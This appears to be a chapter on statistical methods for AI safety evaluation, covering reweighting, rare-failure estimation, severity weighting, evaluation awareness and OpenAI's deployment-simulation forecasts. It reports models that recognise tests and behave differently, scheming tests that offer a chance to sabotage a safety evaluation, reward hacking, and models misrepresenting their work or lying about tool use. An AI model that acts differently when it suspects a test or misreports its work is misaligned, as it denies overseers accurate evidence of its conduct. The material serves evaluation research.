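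A type that is missing from the test set can't receive a weight at all, because its share there is zero and the formula would divide by it. The overall rate still has limits. If the missing type makes up a share m of traffic and the failure rate on everything else is r, then:

r × (1 − m) ≤ overall failure rate ≤ r × (1 − m) + m

The lower limit assumes that the model never fails on the missing type, and the upper limit assumes that it always does. If the invented test had left out encoded requests and they made up 1% of the traffic, Method A's rate would be between 1.89% and 2.89% and Method B's between 4.68% and 5.68%. Method A would be safer even if it failed on every encoded request and Method B failed on none. If the missing share is above about 2.7%, the two ranges overlap and the test can't show which method is safer.

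Reweighting can also make a result much noisier, because a few prompts may end up with most of the weight. In the variance of a weighted average, each weight is squared. A common measure of the damage is the *effective sample size*, roughly the number of equally weighted prompts that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The effective sample size for the 300 invented prompts is about 122. If the test set instead had 290 encoded prompts and only five of each of the other types, as a set built to study encoding might, each role-play prompt would have a weight of 54 and the effective sample size would be about six. One more failure on a role-play prompt would then raise the estimate by 18 percentage points.

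Weighting results by the real shares can make them too noisy to rank two methods reliably. Under equal shares, Method A's rate is 10.3 points higher than Method B's, with a standard error of about 2.1 points (taking the errors as independent), so 300 prompts are enough to rank the methods. Under the real shares, Method B's rate is 2.4 points higher, with a standard error of about 2.3 points, so a ranking based on the same 300 results could easily be wrong. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 100 role-play prompts. Testing 900 role-play prompts instead would reduce the standard error to about 0.8 points.

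*OTROPE* (2026) reports the same problem in a simulation, where estimators that used importance weights performed poorly when the test data and the target data barely overlapped. Capping the weights, as *CORA* does at both ends, reduces the noise, but the adjusted mix then no longer quite matches the traffic. *CORA* does not claim that its weighting fully restores the guarantee it would have without a shift.

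Evaluators should therefore publish the weights with the result. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) does this for a study that reweighted income data to match people of different ages. In one comparison, the median weight was 0.8, the largest was 4.7, and the effective sample size was 75% of the actual one. These mild weights reduced the largest gap between the groups on any feature from 0.56 to 0.16 standard deviations, but did not make the groups match completely.

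### Oversampling and correcting afterwards

Evaluators with access to a log can plan the weights before they sample. They divide the log into types, called *strata*, and sample the rare ones at a higher rate. Each sampled prompt then stands for a known number of prompts in the log, equal to the size of its stratum divided by the number of prompts drawn from it.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) measures how common security vulnerabilities are in 31,132 skills, which are add-on packages of instructions for AI agents. Only 11.5% included scripts, but the researchers made these 40% of their sample to see enough faults in code. To correct for this, they gave skills with scripts a weight of 0.115 / 0.40 = 0.29 and the rest a weight of 0.885 / 0.60 = 1.48.

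Online platforms use a finer version of this weighting to measure how often people see content that breaks the rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a model gives each item a risk score, and items with high scores are more likely to enter the sample. To estimate prevalence, the method divides each item's contribution by the item's probability of selection. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) describes a similar system at Pinterest.

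WildTeaming's filter excluded every prompt that its classifiers missed, so no weighting could account for those prompts. On the platforms, even low-scoring items have a known, nonzero chance of entering the sample, so a poor risk score makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

The drawback of oversampling is that every prompt taken from a rare type means one fewer from a common type. Suppose evaluators can grade only 1,000 of Method A's replies in the invented example. A random sample would contain about ten encoded requests, so the standard error of the failure rate on encoded requests would be about 15 points. If the evaluators take 600 role-play, 100 direct and 300 encoded requests instead, that error falls to about 3 points. But the standard error of the overall failure rate rises slightly, from 0.47 to 0.52 points, because most of Method A's failures in traffic come from role-play.

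To estimate the overall failure rate as precisely as possible, evaluators should oversample the kinds of prompts where failures are concentrated, but they seldom know which kinds those are. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) points out that the ideal sampling plan would require the labels that the sample is supposed to provide. It recommends combining strata with risk scores, so that a badly calibrated score does less harm.

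### Failures too rare to sample

Some failures are too rare to appear in a random sample of practical size. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of 1 million would probably miss. They suggest that future versions of their method could sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for the resulting bias, and they cite earlier work on rare outputs, which might help.

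A failure can be rare because few prompts cause it or because a given prompt causes it only occasionally. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study rare prompts. They let p(x) be the probability of an input x in the traffic of interest and q(x) its probability under a search that favours inputs likely to cause the failure. The evaluators sample from q and weight each failure by:

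p(x) / q(x)

The average of the weighted results is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate under p. This applies the same correction as before to individual inputs instead of types.

Wu and Hilton tested the idea on language models with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by current standards. They counted the choice of a particular next token as a "failure", and picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To measure the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs, too few for random sampling to find anything in almost all cases. Importance sampling gave the best estimates on average. Methods that extrapolated from a distribution fitted to the model's internal activity were less accurate, but still better than random sampling.

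One of Wu and Hilton's samplers adapts GCG, the search that produces gibberish jailbreaks. They argue that any red-teaming method could become a way to estimate frequency if evaluators can calculate the ratio p(x) / q(x). That would connect constructed attacks directly to natural traffic, but the condition is hard to meet. Wu and Hilton knew p(x) because they had defined the inputs themselves, as strings of independently drawn tokens, but nobody knows the probability that a user will type a particular jailbreak. A language model trained to imitate users could provide an estimate, though its accuracy would depend on how well the model imitates them.

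Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often discovers no input that triggers the rarest outputs, and so returns an estimate of zero. Their own method uses the model's internal activity. It usually beat the strongest earlier method of that kind when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate. The choice of estimator therefore depends on how much worse it is to miss a real risk than to raise a false alarm.

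Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model gives a harmful reply to one fixed query. They make an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity so that it refuses less, sample replies from that version, and weight each reply by how likely the original model was to produce it. Here the weights are easy to calculate because both versions assign a probability to every token. On five open models, the estimates generally agreed with brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

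Rare replies can change which model looks safer. When Angell and colleagues took only Llama 3.1 8B's most likely reply to each of 313 plain harmful queries, 1.6% of the replies were harmful. But in 10,000 tries per query, the model gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the queries. Qwen2.5 7B looked slightly less safe than Llama when they drew only a few replies per query, but safer after about 1,000. The method requires access to a model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to most leading commercial models. It also doesn't estimate how often users send each query, and Angell and colleagues suggest building a model of ordinary users as a next step.

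In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small set of queries to a much larger one. For each query, they estimate the probability that it elicits the bad behaviour. Let p(n) be the level that only one query in n exceeds. For large n, they find that this level roughly follows a straight line on a suitable scale:

−log(−log p(n)) ≈ c + d × log n

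They fit c and d to the ten highest values in the test and extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment. They use this line to predict how dangerous the most dangerous query will be, how many queries will exceed a chosen danger level, and how likely at least one bad reply is.

Jones and colleagues tried this on model-written requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from 900, 86% of their predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, the average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so the predictions that missed were probably far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

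These forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so they can correct for a test that is too small but not for one with the wrong mix of prompts. If an evaluator fits the line to elaborate constructed jailbreaks, the forecast estimates how bad the worst of many more such jailbreaks would be, which may have little to do with the worst query from ordinary users.

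### Severity

The formulas so far count every failure equally, whether the model writes an insult or explains how to make a nerve agent. Evaluators can include the difference as a further weight:

expected harm = Σ (share) × (failure rate) × (severity of a failure)

This can reverse an order that prevalence seemed to have settled. Return to the invented example with its real shares, and suppose that people who encode their requests tend to ask for worse things. Give failures on role-play and direct requests a severity of 1 and vary the severity of failures on encoded requests:

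| Severity of a failure on an encoded request | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.29 | 4.73 |
| 3 | 3.09 | 4.83 |
| 8 | 5.09 | 5.08 |
| 24 | 11.49 | 5.88 |

The methods are almost equal at a severity of 8, even though encoded requests are still only 1% of the harmful ones. Published severity weights fall on both sides of 8. *HALF* (2025), a fairness test for language models, weights severe, moderate and mild areas of use 3:2:1. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical advice, weights severe, moderate and mild harms 24:8:1. Applied here, 3 to 1 would favour Method A and 24 to 1 would favour Method B, though those ratios were designed for other purposes.

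The reasons for choosing such weights matter as much as the weights. *First, do NOHARM* chose its weights by searching a grid of possible values for those that kept the ranking of models most stable. A stable ranking is useful, but it isn't evidence that a severe medical error is 24 times as bad as a mild one. *SciHazard* (2026), a test of dangerous scientific requests, multiplies each reply's score by the request's hazard level, from 1 to 5. A level-5 request therefore counts five times as much as a level-1 request with an equally harmful reply, even though numbered levels normally indicate only order.

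Severity also depends on who receives the reply. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) has evaluators rate the severity of a possible harm separately from its likelihood for a particular user. One example is advising someone with no income to take on a large debt, which might be harmless advice for someone else. *HALF* moves translation into its severe category when the text is a medical consent form or an asylum application.

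Evaluators can learn from user logs how often people send a type of prompt, but not how much a failure on it matters. Whoever is responsible for the deployment has to decide that and state the decision openly. For a general chatbot this is usually the developer, and for a triage tool it may be the hospital. A regulator can set minimum weights for either. Evaluators should still report the failure rate for each type of prompt, so that a hospital and a games company can apply their own prompt frequencies and severity weights to the same test results.

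## Ecological validity and models that recognise a test

Prevalence weighting gives the right total only if a model fails as often on a test's prompts as on users' prompts of the same type. *Ecological validity* is the degree to which behaviour in a test matches behaviour in actual use.

The psychologist Egon Brunswik introduced the term "ecological validity" in the 1940s with a different meaning. In his work on perception, a cue's ecological validity was how reliably it indicated something about the surroundings. Haze over a hill, for instance, is a fairly good sign that the hill is far away. A log-based test set is closer to what he called "representative design", which meant studying people in a fair sample of the situations they actually meet.

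A test has *construct validity* if it measures the property it is meant to measure. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, sent HarmBench requests to 35 open models with different framing sentences and scored the replies in two ways. The framing had a significant effect in 1 of 140 comparisons when replies were scored by keyword search, and in 21 when a language model judged them. At least one of these methods measured compliance poorly, and more realistic prompts would not have fixed that.

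*External validity* is whether a result holds beyond the models, prompts and conditions in the test. If an encoding defeats twenty models from different developers, that finding generalises well, even if no user ever sends encoded text. Ecological validity is narrower because it concerns only whether a result holds in the setting where people use the model.

### The parts of a realistic test

A test that uses real prompts from a log can still be artificial if it leaves out the conversation before each prompt, which can change what the prompt means. "How many would I need?" is harmless after a question about eggs for a cake but alarming after one about sleeping pills. Williams and colleagues therefore keep the earlier messages.

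Ecological validity also depends on the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a company gives the model before the user's first message. A bank may tell its chatbot to discuss only banking, so a test without those instructions measures a different product from the one customers use. Tests of agents need working tools as well. If a simulated browser returns the same page for every address, the model's next steps are weak evidence of what it would do on the real web.

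Even a complete transcript can leave out the user's circumstances. *Safe for Whom?* examines how much this matters for advice on health and money. The researchers collected 2,700 Reddit posts and used a language model to distil them into general questions, which they put to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or finance wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, covering factors such as income, debt, illness and isolation. OpenAI's o3 model then rated the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, once without a client profile and once with one.

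The replies scored about 5 (safe) without a profile, but the same replies scored about 3 (somewhat unsafe) with a high-vulnerability profile. With a medium-vulnerability profile, the score dropped by about a point for replies about health and hardly changed for those about money. With a low-vulnerability profile, it stayed about the same or rose.

In a second experiment, the researchers added one, three or five facts about the client to the question so that the model could adapt its advice. They tried both the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safety and those that chatbot users said they would be most likely to mention. The two lists largely overlapped, so the choice made little difference. For highly vulnerable clients, the score rose from 3 to almost 4, but stayed about a point below the score that o3 gave without a profile.

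Human experts did not check o3's ratings, and a judge given details of a client's debts and illnesses may mark down almost any advice. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, although its direction was the same for all three models. Sampling real prompts would not close the gap. WildChat, for example, records a user's income or health only if the user mentioned it.

A model's reply in a test usually has no consequences. Nobody receives a phishing email the model writes, and no money moves. Details in the prompt can reveal this. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) shows this with 2,587 pairs of harmful requests. In one pair, the user wants a false post about vaccines for a health forum. One version gives the forum a plausible web address, and the other gives it an address containing "mockplatform.example".

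Some tasks look like tests even in a realistic environment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which describes testing at the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment from suspicion caused by the task itself. Many of the risks that the institute tests for arise only in high-stakes work that people probably don't yet give to models, so a model could reasonably suspect a test even if every tool behaved perfectly.

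### How often models recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, or its explicit reasoning that it is. Researchers use the word "aware" loosely, and Abdelnabi and Salem say they intend no comparison with human awareness. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) recounts an early case from 2024, when Anthropic reported that Claude 3 Opus had reasoned about being tested during an information-retrieval task.

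Recognition distorts a score only if the model also behaves differently because of it. Let r be the share of prompts that the model takes for tests, and suppose that the test prompts are otherwise just like those in use. Then:

test failure rate − failure rate in use = (r in the test − r in use) × (failure rate when it suspects a test − failure rate when it does not)

Suppose a model fails on 1% of the prompts it classifies as tests and 5% of the others. If it classifies every test prompt and 5% of users' prompts as tests, its failure rate is 1% in testing and 4.8% in use. The two rates would be equal if the model failed equally often whether or not it classified a prompt as a test, or if it classified the same share of prompts as tests in both settings.

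Williams and colleagues measured test recognition with GPT-5.2 in three ways. First, they gave a complete transcript to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether the transcript came from real use or a test. Second, a monitor checked the model's original reasoning for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test (a test for behaviour such as deception). Third, another monitor looked for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how someone will check or grade the work.

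| Source of the transcripts | Labelled as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Four capability tests | 98.9% to 100% | 0% | 0.8% to 29.1% |

Scheming tests give a model a chance to deceive or work against its overseers, and reward-hacking tests give it a chance to game the scoring. In the simulated deployment, GPT-5.2 wrote new replies to real users' earlier conversations. By the first measure, the rate at which GPT-5.2 suspects a test differs from the rate in real use by about 94 percentage points for traditional tests and about a quarter of a point for the simulation. If GPT-5.2 behaves differently when it suspects a test, nearly all of that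 change would affect its scores on traditional tests and almost none would affect its score in the simulation.

The 26.8% rate depends heavily on one test. About 6,000 of the 10,000 scheming transcripts came from a test of whether the model would sabotage a safety evaluation, and the rate there was 43.7%. In 8 of the other 14 scheming tests, the monitor found no mention of an alignment test. If all 15 tests counted equally, the average rate would be about 4.5%.

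The near-perfect detection rates should also be interpreted cautiously. When Williams and colleagues read the detector's reasoning, it seemed to rely largely on obvious formatting, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the production conversations it labelled as tests came from people informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The comparison did not include a standard set of harmful requests such as HarmBench, so it does not show how recognisable constructed jailbreak tests are.

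Other studies have tried to separate format from purpose. In the best-known early measurement, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked leading models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. Devbunova (2026) reports in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* that these models reached an AUC of about 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5.

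Devbunova trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell benchmark questions from ordinary user prompts. She then had another model rewrite user prompts as multiple-choice questions or word problems, and the probe labelled 94.5% of the rewritten prompts as tests. A second probe, trained on data in which format did not indicate whether a prompt was a test, labelled only 7.2% of them as tests. A multiple-choice layout is a highly valid cue for a test in Brunswik's sense, and the first probe had learned little else. Neither probe labelled any HarmBench prompt as a test. Devbunova studied only one model, Llama 3.1 8B.

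Nayan and colleagues found the same weakness when they asked models directly. On 500 chats, 24 of 37 open models beat chance. The best had an AUC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. When the researchers varied format and purpose separately, the best score fell to 0.622, and Gemma 2 9B dropped from 0.676 to 0.508. These results weaken earlier evidence from probes, including the finding in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) that larger models are better at detecting tests. Part of that trend may come from larger models being more sensitive to format.

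For safety prompts, the most direct comparison comes from Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They counted how often the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, mentioned that the user might be testing it:

| Prompts | Reasoning mentions a possible test |
|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, plain harmful requests | 7.5% |
| WildChat, real users' prompts | 9.5% |
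| HarmBench, harmful requests | 14.0% |
| SG-Bench, harmful requests in jailbreaks | 29.5% |

The percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 replies per set, so the first three sets may not really differ, and only the jailbreaks clearly differ from the rest. Plain harmful requests from a benchmark may look little more like a test than WildChat conversations do, perhaps because many WildChat users were themselves trying to see what the model would do.

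Counts like these miss any recognition that the model does not put into words. Donnelly and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of two Claude models. When the institute asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, but the share of interactions in which the model raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that a probe of internal activity could distinguish tests from WildChat prompts in all six open models studied, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. But the probe's score for a prompt hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test, with a correlation below 0.19 in every model.

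Donnelly and colleagues checked this more directly by training a version of Qwen3.5-27B to add a § sign to its answer whenever it classified a prompt as a test, without mentioning tests in its reasoning. None of the three families of methods they tried for reading the model's internal activity could reliably predict when the sign would appear. With no system prompt, the model added the sign on 90.8% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge exam, 7.7% of WildChat prompts and no HarmBench prompts. This model, too, seems to have responded mainly to prompts that look like exams.

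### Whether recognition changes behaviour

In the simplest experiments, researchers tell the model that a request is hypothetical, real or part of a test. In the HarmBench experiment by Nayan and colleagues, the 35 models complied with 18.0% of the unmodified requests on average. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the models were told that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when they were told that the situation was real. Any sentence that raises the stakes may make a model more careful, so the effect of mentioning a grader is not clearly an effect of being tested.

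Calling a request hypothetical sometimes had the opposite effect. It raised compliance by 30 percentage points in Qwen2-7B, though the average across all the models barely changed. In a separate experiment with paired requests, the hypothetical version cut one small DeepSeek model's outright refusals from 16.5% to 10.7%. The model's compliance stayed at about 11%, while its ambiguous replies increased. An evaluator who counted only refusals would have seen a decline in safety that the compliance figures do not support.

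Abdelnabi and Salem altered the models instead of the prompts. They found the directions in three open reasoning models' internal activity that accompanied reasoning about tests, then edited the models' weights to strengthen or weaken those directions. In QwQ-32B, the edits raised the share of HarmBench replies whose reasoning mentioned a test from 22.9% to 54.7%, or lowered it to zero. Strengthening the directions made the models carry out more of the harmful requests that contained obviously fake details. With realistic details, the effects differed by model, and weakening the directions doubled the number of harmful requests that Qwen3-32B carried out. A model that recognises a test could therefore look safer or more dangerous than it is. The edits also changed how often the models treated a scenario as fictional, so suspicion of a test may not account for the whole effect.

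Other results are mixed. According to Donnelly and colleagues, Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues (2026) made similar changes in open reasoning models and found small effects at most. Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) found that models could score as safer after learning how evaluations are designed, even when they never mentioned being evaluated. Across the measures that Nayan and colleagues compared, only 1 of 15 correlations was significant, a strong negative one (−0.79) between how well a model detected tests and how well it resisted the framing of a request. Skill at spotting tests may therefore be related to how much framing changes a model's behaviour, but a correlation across models does not show that recognising a test causes the change.

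The evidence on whether suspecting a test changes GPT-5.2's behaviour is indirect. Williams and colleagues had a monitor rate, from 0 to 4, how much the model's statements about being in an alignment test influenced its decisions. The average was 1.14 in scheming tests, 0.05 in reward-hacking tests and 0.0006 in production. These averages include replies that never mention a test, so much of the difference reflects how often the model mentions one. The monitor also inferred influence from the model's reasoning and actions. A direct measurement would require removing the suspicion and checking whether GPT-5.2 acted differently.

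The uncertainty already has practical consequences. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of an Anthropic model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

Evaluators who cannot measure the change in behaviour can still make their tests harder to recognise. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) surveys several methods. One scores each step of a simulated interaction for realism and revises the steps that score badly. Another adds a test prompt to the end of a real record of an agent's work, and a third replays production conversations, as Williams and colleagues do. These methods mostly make the environment more realistic, but they cannot make an unusual task ordinary. A request inviting a model to sabotage a safety evaluation will probably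 look like a test even when it follows a real record of work.

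## Predicting failure rates after release from replayed conversations

In June 2026, Williams and colleagues published a method for predicting how often a new model will misbehave after release. In a *deployment simulation*, the new model answers messages that people sent to its predecessor, and a grader measures how often the new model misbehaves. OpenAI can later compare this forecast with the failure rate in real use. A benchmark score is hard to prove wrong because it does not predict anything that evaluators could check after release.

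### How the simulation works

Suppose OpenAI is about to release GPT-5.4 while people are still using GPT-5.2. The researchers pick random user messages from GPT-5.2's traffic, with the conversation before each one, and have GPT-5.4 write the next reply. An automated auditor then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the researchers' list. The researchers add anything important and finalize the grading instructions for every category. GPT-5 Thinking grades each new reply, and the share it flags in each category is the forecast for that category. After release, the same grader applies the same instructions to GPT-5.4's real replies.

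Each simulation covers only one reply per conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

Of the 1.3 million conversations in the study, about 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The data include no predecessor for GPT-5, so the four releases yield three sets of forecasts. Eleven of the 20 categories cover disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine cover dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

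The same grader produces both the forecast and the outcome, so a close match shows only that the simulation predicted the grader's labels. If the grader flags some harmless replies, the error appears in both and the match still looks good. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports such errors, attributing a poor score for hate on Challenging Prompts to requests to translate hateful text, which OpenAI's policy allows.

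### How close the forecasts came

Williams and colleagues measure accuracy with a *multiplicative error*:

error = the larger of (forecast / actual) and (actual / forecast)

The forecast error is the larger of the forecast and actual rates divided by the smaller, so a perfect forecast has an error of 1. If the actual rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 both have an error of 1.5. A ratio suits rates of very different sizes, since missing by 5 per 100,000 hardly matters when the actual rate is 300 but matters a lot when it is 2. A count of zero would make the ratio infinite, so the researchers estimate each rate as (K + ½) / (N + 1), where K is the number of flagged replies and N is the number graded.

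OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a median error of 1.5. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. Across the 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

These figures are less impressive than they sound, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both misrepresented their work about 260 times per 100,000 replies and gave unsafe replies on self-harm about four or five times. Reusing GPT-5.2's rates as forecasts for GPT-5.4 would therefore have worked about as well as the simulation. Calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the reused rates, and the median error is about 1.5 for both. The simulation is worth running only if it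 can predict how rates change from one model to the next.

### Predicting the direction of change

OpenAI already had a test, Challenging Prompts, for comparing a new model with the last one. It uses prompts selected from production because earlier models failed on them. The prompts cover nine of the disallowed-content categories, giving 27 comparisons over the three releases. For each comparison, Williams and colleagues checked whether each test had correctly predicted a rise or fall in the production rate.

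| Comparisons | Number | Simulation correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |
| Production rate changed at least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| The same, without ties | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Production rate changed less than 1.5-fold | 14 | 8 | 9 |

Replayed conversations correctly predicted whether the failure rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. But three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were on extremism, where every model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 passed all the prompts. The test therefore predicted no change, and the researchers counted that as wrong each time. This is a weakness, since a test that every model passes can't show which model is better, but in these three cases the test didn't predict a change in the wrong direction. The extremism prompts did separate models later, when GPT-5.5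 failed 7.5% of them.

The simulation's three correct predictions on extremism could also be due to chance. For GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, for example, the simulated rates were 0.7 and 1.3 per 100,000. That is a difference of about one reply if each simulation covered about 200,000 replies, which would fit OpenAI's statement that it can't measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The other two differences are about as small.

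The 1.5-fold threshold also depends on how much the real rate changes, which a developer doesn't know before release. The result for all 27 comparisons, 74% against 59%, is therefore a better guide to how far to trust a prediction. Without the ties, that result becomes 17 against 16 out of 24.

In most cases the two tests agreed. For GPT-5.2, the simulation predicted a fall in all nine categories and Challenging Prompts predicted a fall in eight, with the usual tie on extremism. Both missed a rise in sexual content from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000. Leaving out ties, the tests pointed in opposite directions only five times:

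| New model and category | Production, per 100,000 | Simulation, per 100,000 | Failures on Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, violent wrongdoing | 35.2 → 19.7 | 26.1 → 14.3 | 1.8% → 4.1% |
| GPT-5.1, non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 → 23.6 | 27.9 → 21.3 | 11.4% → 16.3% |
| GPT-5.4, violent wrongdoing | 24.9 → 15.9 | 26.2 → 15.9 | 2.1% → 2.9% |
| GPT-5.4, sexual content | 88.7 → 110.2 | 100.3 → 92.1 | 3.9% → 6.7% |
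| GPT-5.4, harassment | 56.0 → 63.4 | 37.6 → 36.5 | 19.0% → 21.0% |

The simulation was right in the first three rows and Challenging Prompts in the last two. The first row shows the clearest rank reversal. GPT-5.1 helped with violent crime more often than GPT-5 on Challenging Prompts, but a little over half as often in production. Even with only 200,000 replies per model, that drop would be from about 70 violations to 39, which is too large to attribute to chance. The rise on Challenging Prompts is less certain because it would amount to only about seven extra failures in a set of 300 prompts.

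Both results could be correct. GPT-5.1 may have done worse on the kinds of requests that earlier models handled badly while doing better on the ordinary requests that cause most violations in production. The simulation takes its mix of requests from production traffic, so it would show the improvement.

Changes in measurement are another reason to be cautious about small differences on Challenging Prompts. Williams and colleagues report a 16.3% failure rate for GPT-5.1 on non-violent wrongdoing, using figures comparable with those in the GPT-5.4 system card. The GPT-5.5 card, published about seven weeks after GPT-5.4's first forecasts, puts it at 1.0%.

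### Against a forecast of no change

A stricter test is whether the simulation predicts failure rates more accurately than assuming that the new model will fail as often as the last one. Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypotheses that it would do so for GPT-5.4 and that it would outperform Challenging Prompts.

For these tests, they scored each forecast p by how improbable it made the actual count of K failures in N replies:

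score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

Lower scores are better. The test statistic is the difference in score between two methods, averaged over the categories. The p-value is the fraction of all possible sign combinations of the category differences for which the average favours the simulation at least as strongly as the observed average does. Nine categories give 512 combinations, so the p-value of 0.047 in the final comparison with Challenging Prompts corresponds to 24 of them.

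The forecasts went through three versions:

| Version | Against no change | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | Better in 11 of 20 categories, p = 0.64 | Better in 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before anyone on the team saw the outcomes | 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

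Williams and colleagues improved the simulation's realism between March and April. They later corrected two mistakes that had made the simulation look better. They had miscalculated the forecasts from Challenging Prompts, and they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Because they made these corrections after seeing the outcomes, they say the simulation's final win over Challenging Prompts should not count as confirmatory. They made only the March forecasts entirely before release, and those were not significantly better than either alternative.

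This scoring rule penalises a twofold error much more on a common behaviour than on a rare one, so a few common behaviours largely decided how the simulation compared with a forecast of no change. The simulation's one striking success was on lying about tools. GPT-5.2 did this 65.0 times per 100,000 replies, and the simulation forecast 198.2 for GPT-5.4, close to the actual rate of 206.8. For fabricated facts, the simulation forecast 127.2 but the actual rate was 322.3, so reusing GPT-5.2's rate of 267.7 would have been much closer. The simulation's advantage over the no-change forecast in the first category and its disadvantage in the second nearly cancel out.

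The largest error was on *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Using GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have underestimated the actual rate by a factor of about three. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how much anyone can currently rely on the method.

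The comparison with Challenging Prompts also depends on how the researchers converted those results into rates. For each category, they fitted a straight line, on logarithmic scales, to the test results and production rates of three earlier models. Three points are very few for fitting a line. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, so the line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The actual rate was 11.4, and the simulation had predicted 12.0. Almost all of the simulation's advantage comes from non-violent wrongdoing, sexual content and extremism. OpenAI never meant Challenging Prompts to estimate rates in ordinary traffic, and warns in its system cards that they don't.

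Compared with reusing the last model's production rate, the simulation did better when there was more change to predict. It had the smaller multiplicative error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues attribute the weaker result in those 9 partly to a fixed bias in their simulation. Reusing the last rate avoids that bias because it involves no simulation.

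One way to remove a fixed bias is to simulate both models and apply the simulated change to the old model's real rate:

forecast = old production rate × (simulated rate of new model / simulated rate of old model)

The published rates for the nine disallowed-content categories make it possible to try this. These are the median errors:

| New model | Simulation alone | No change | Old rate × simulated change |
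|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

No method is best for all three releases. The combination looks promising for GPT-5.4, but nine categories are too few to justify preferring it.

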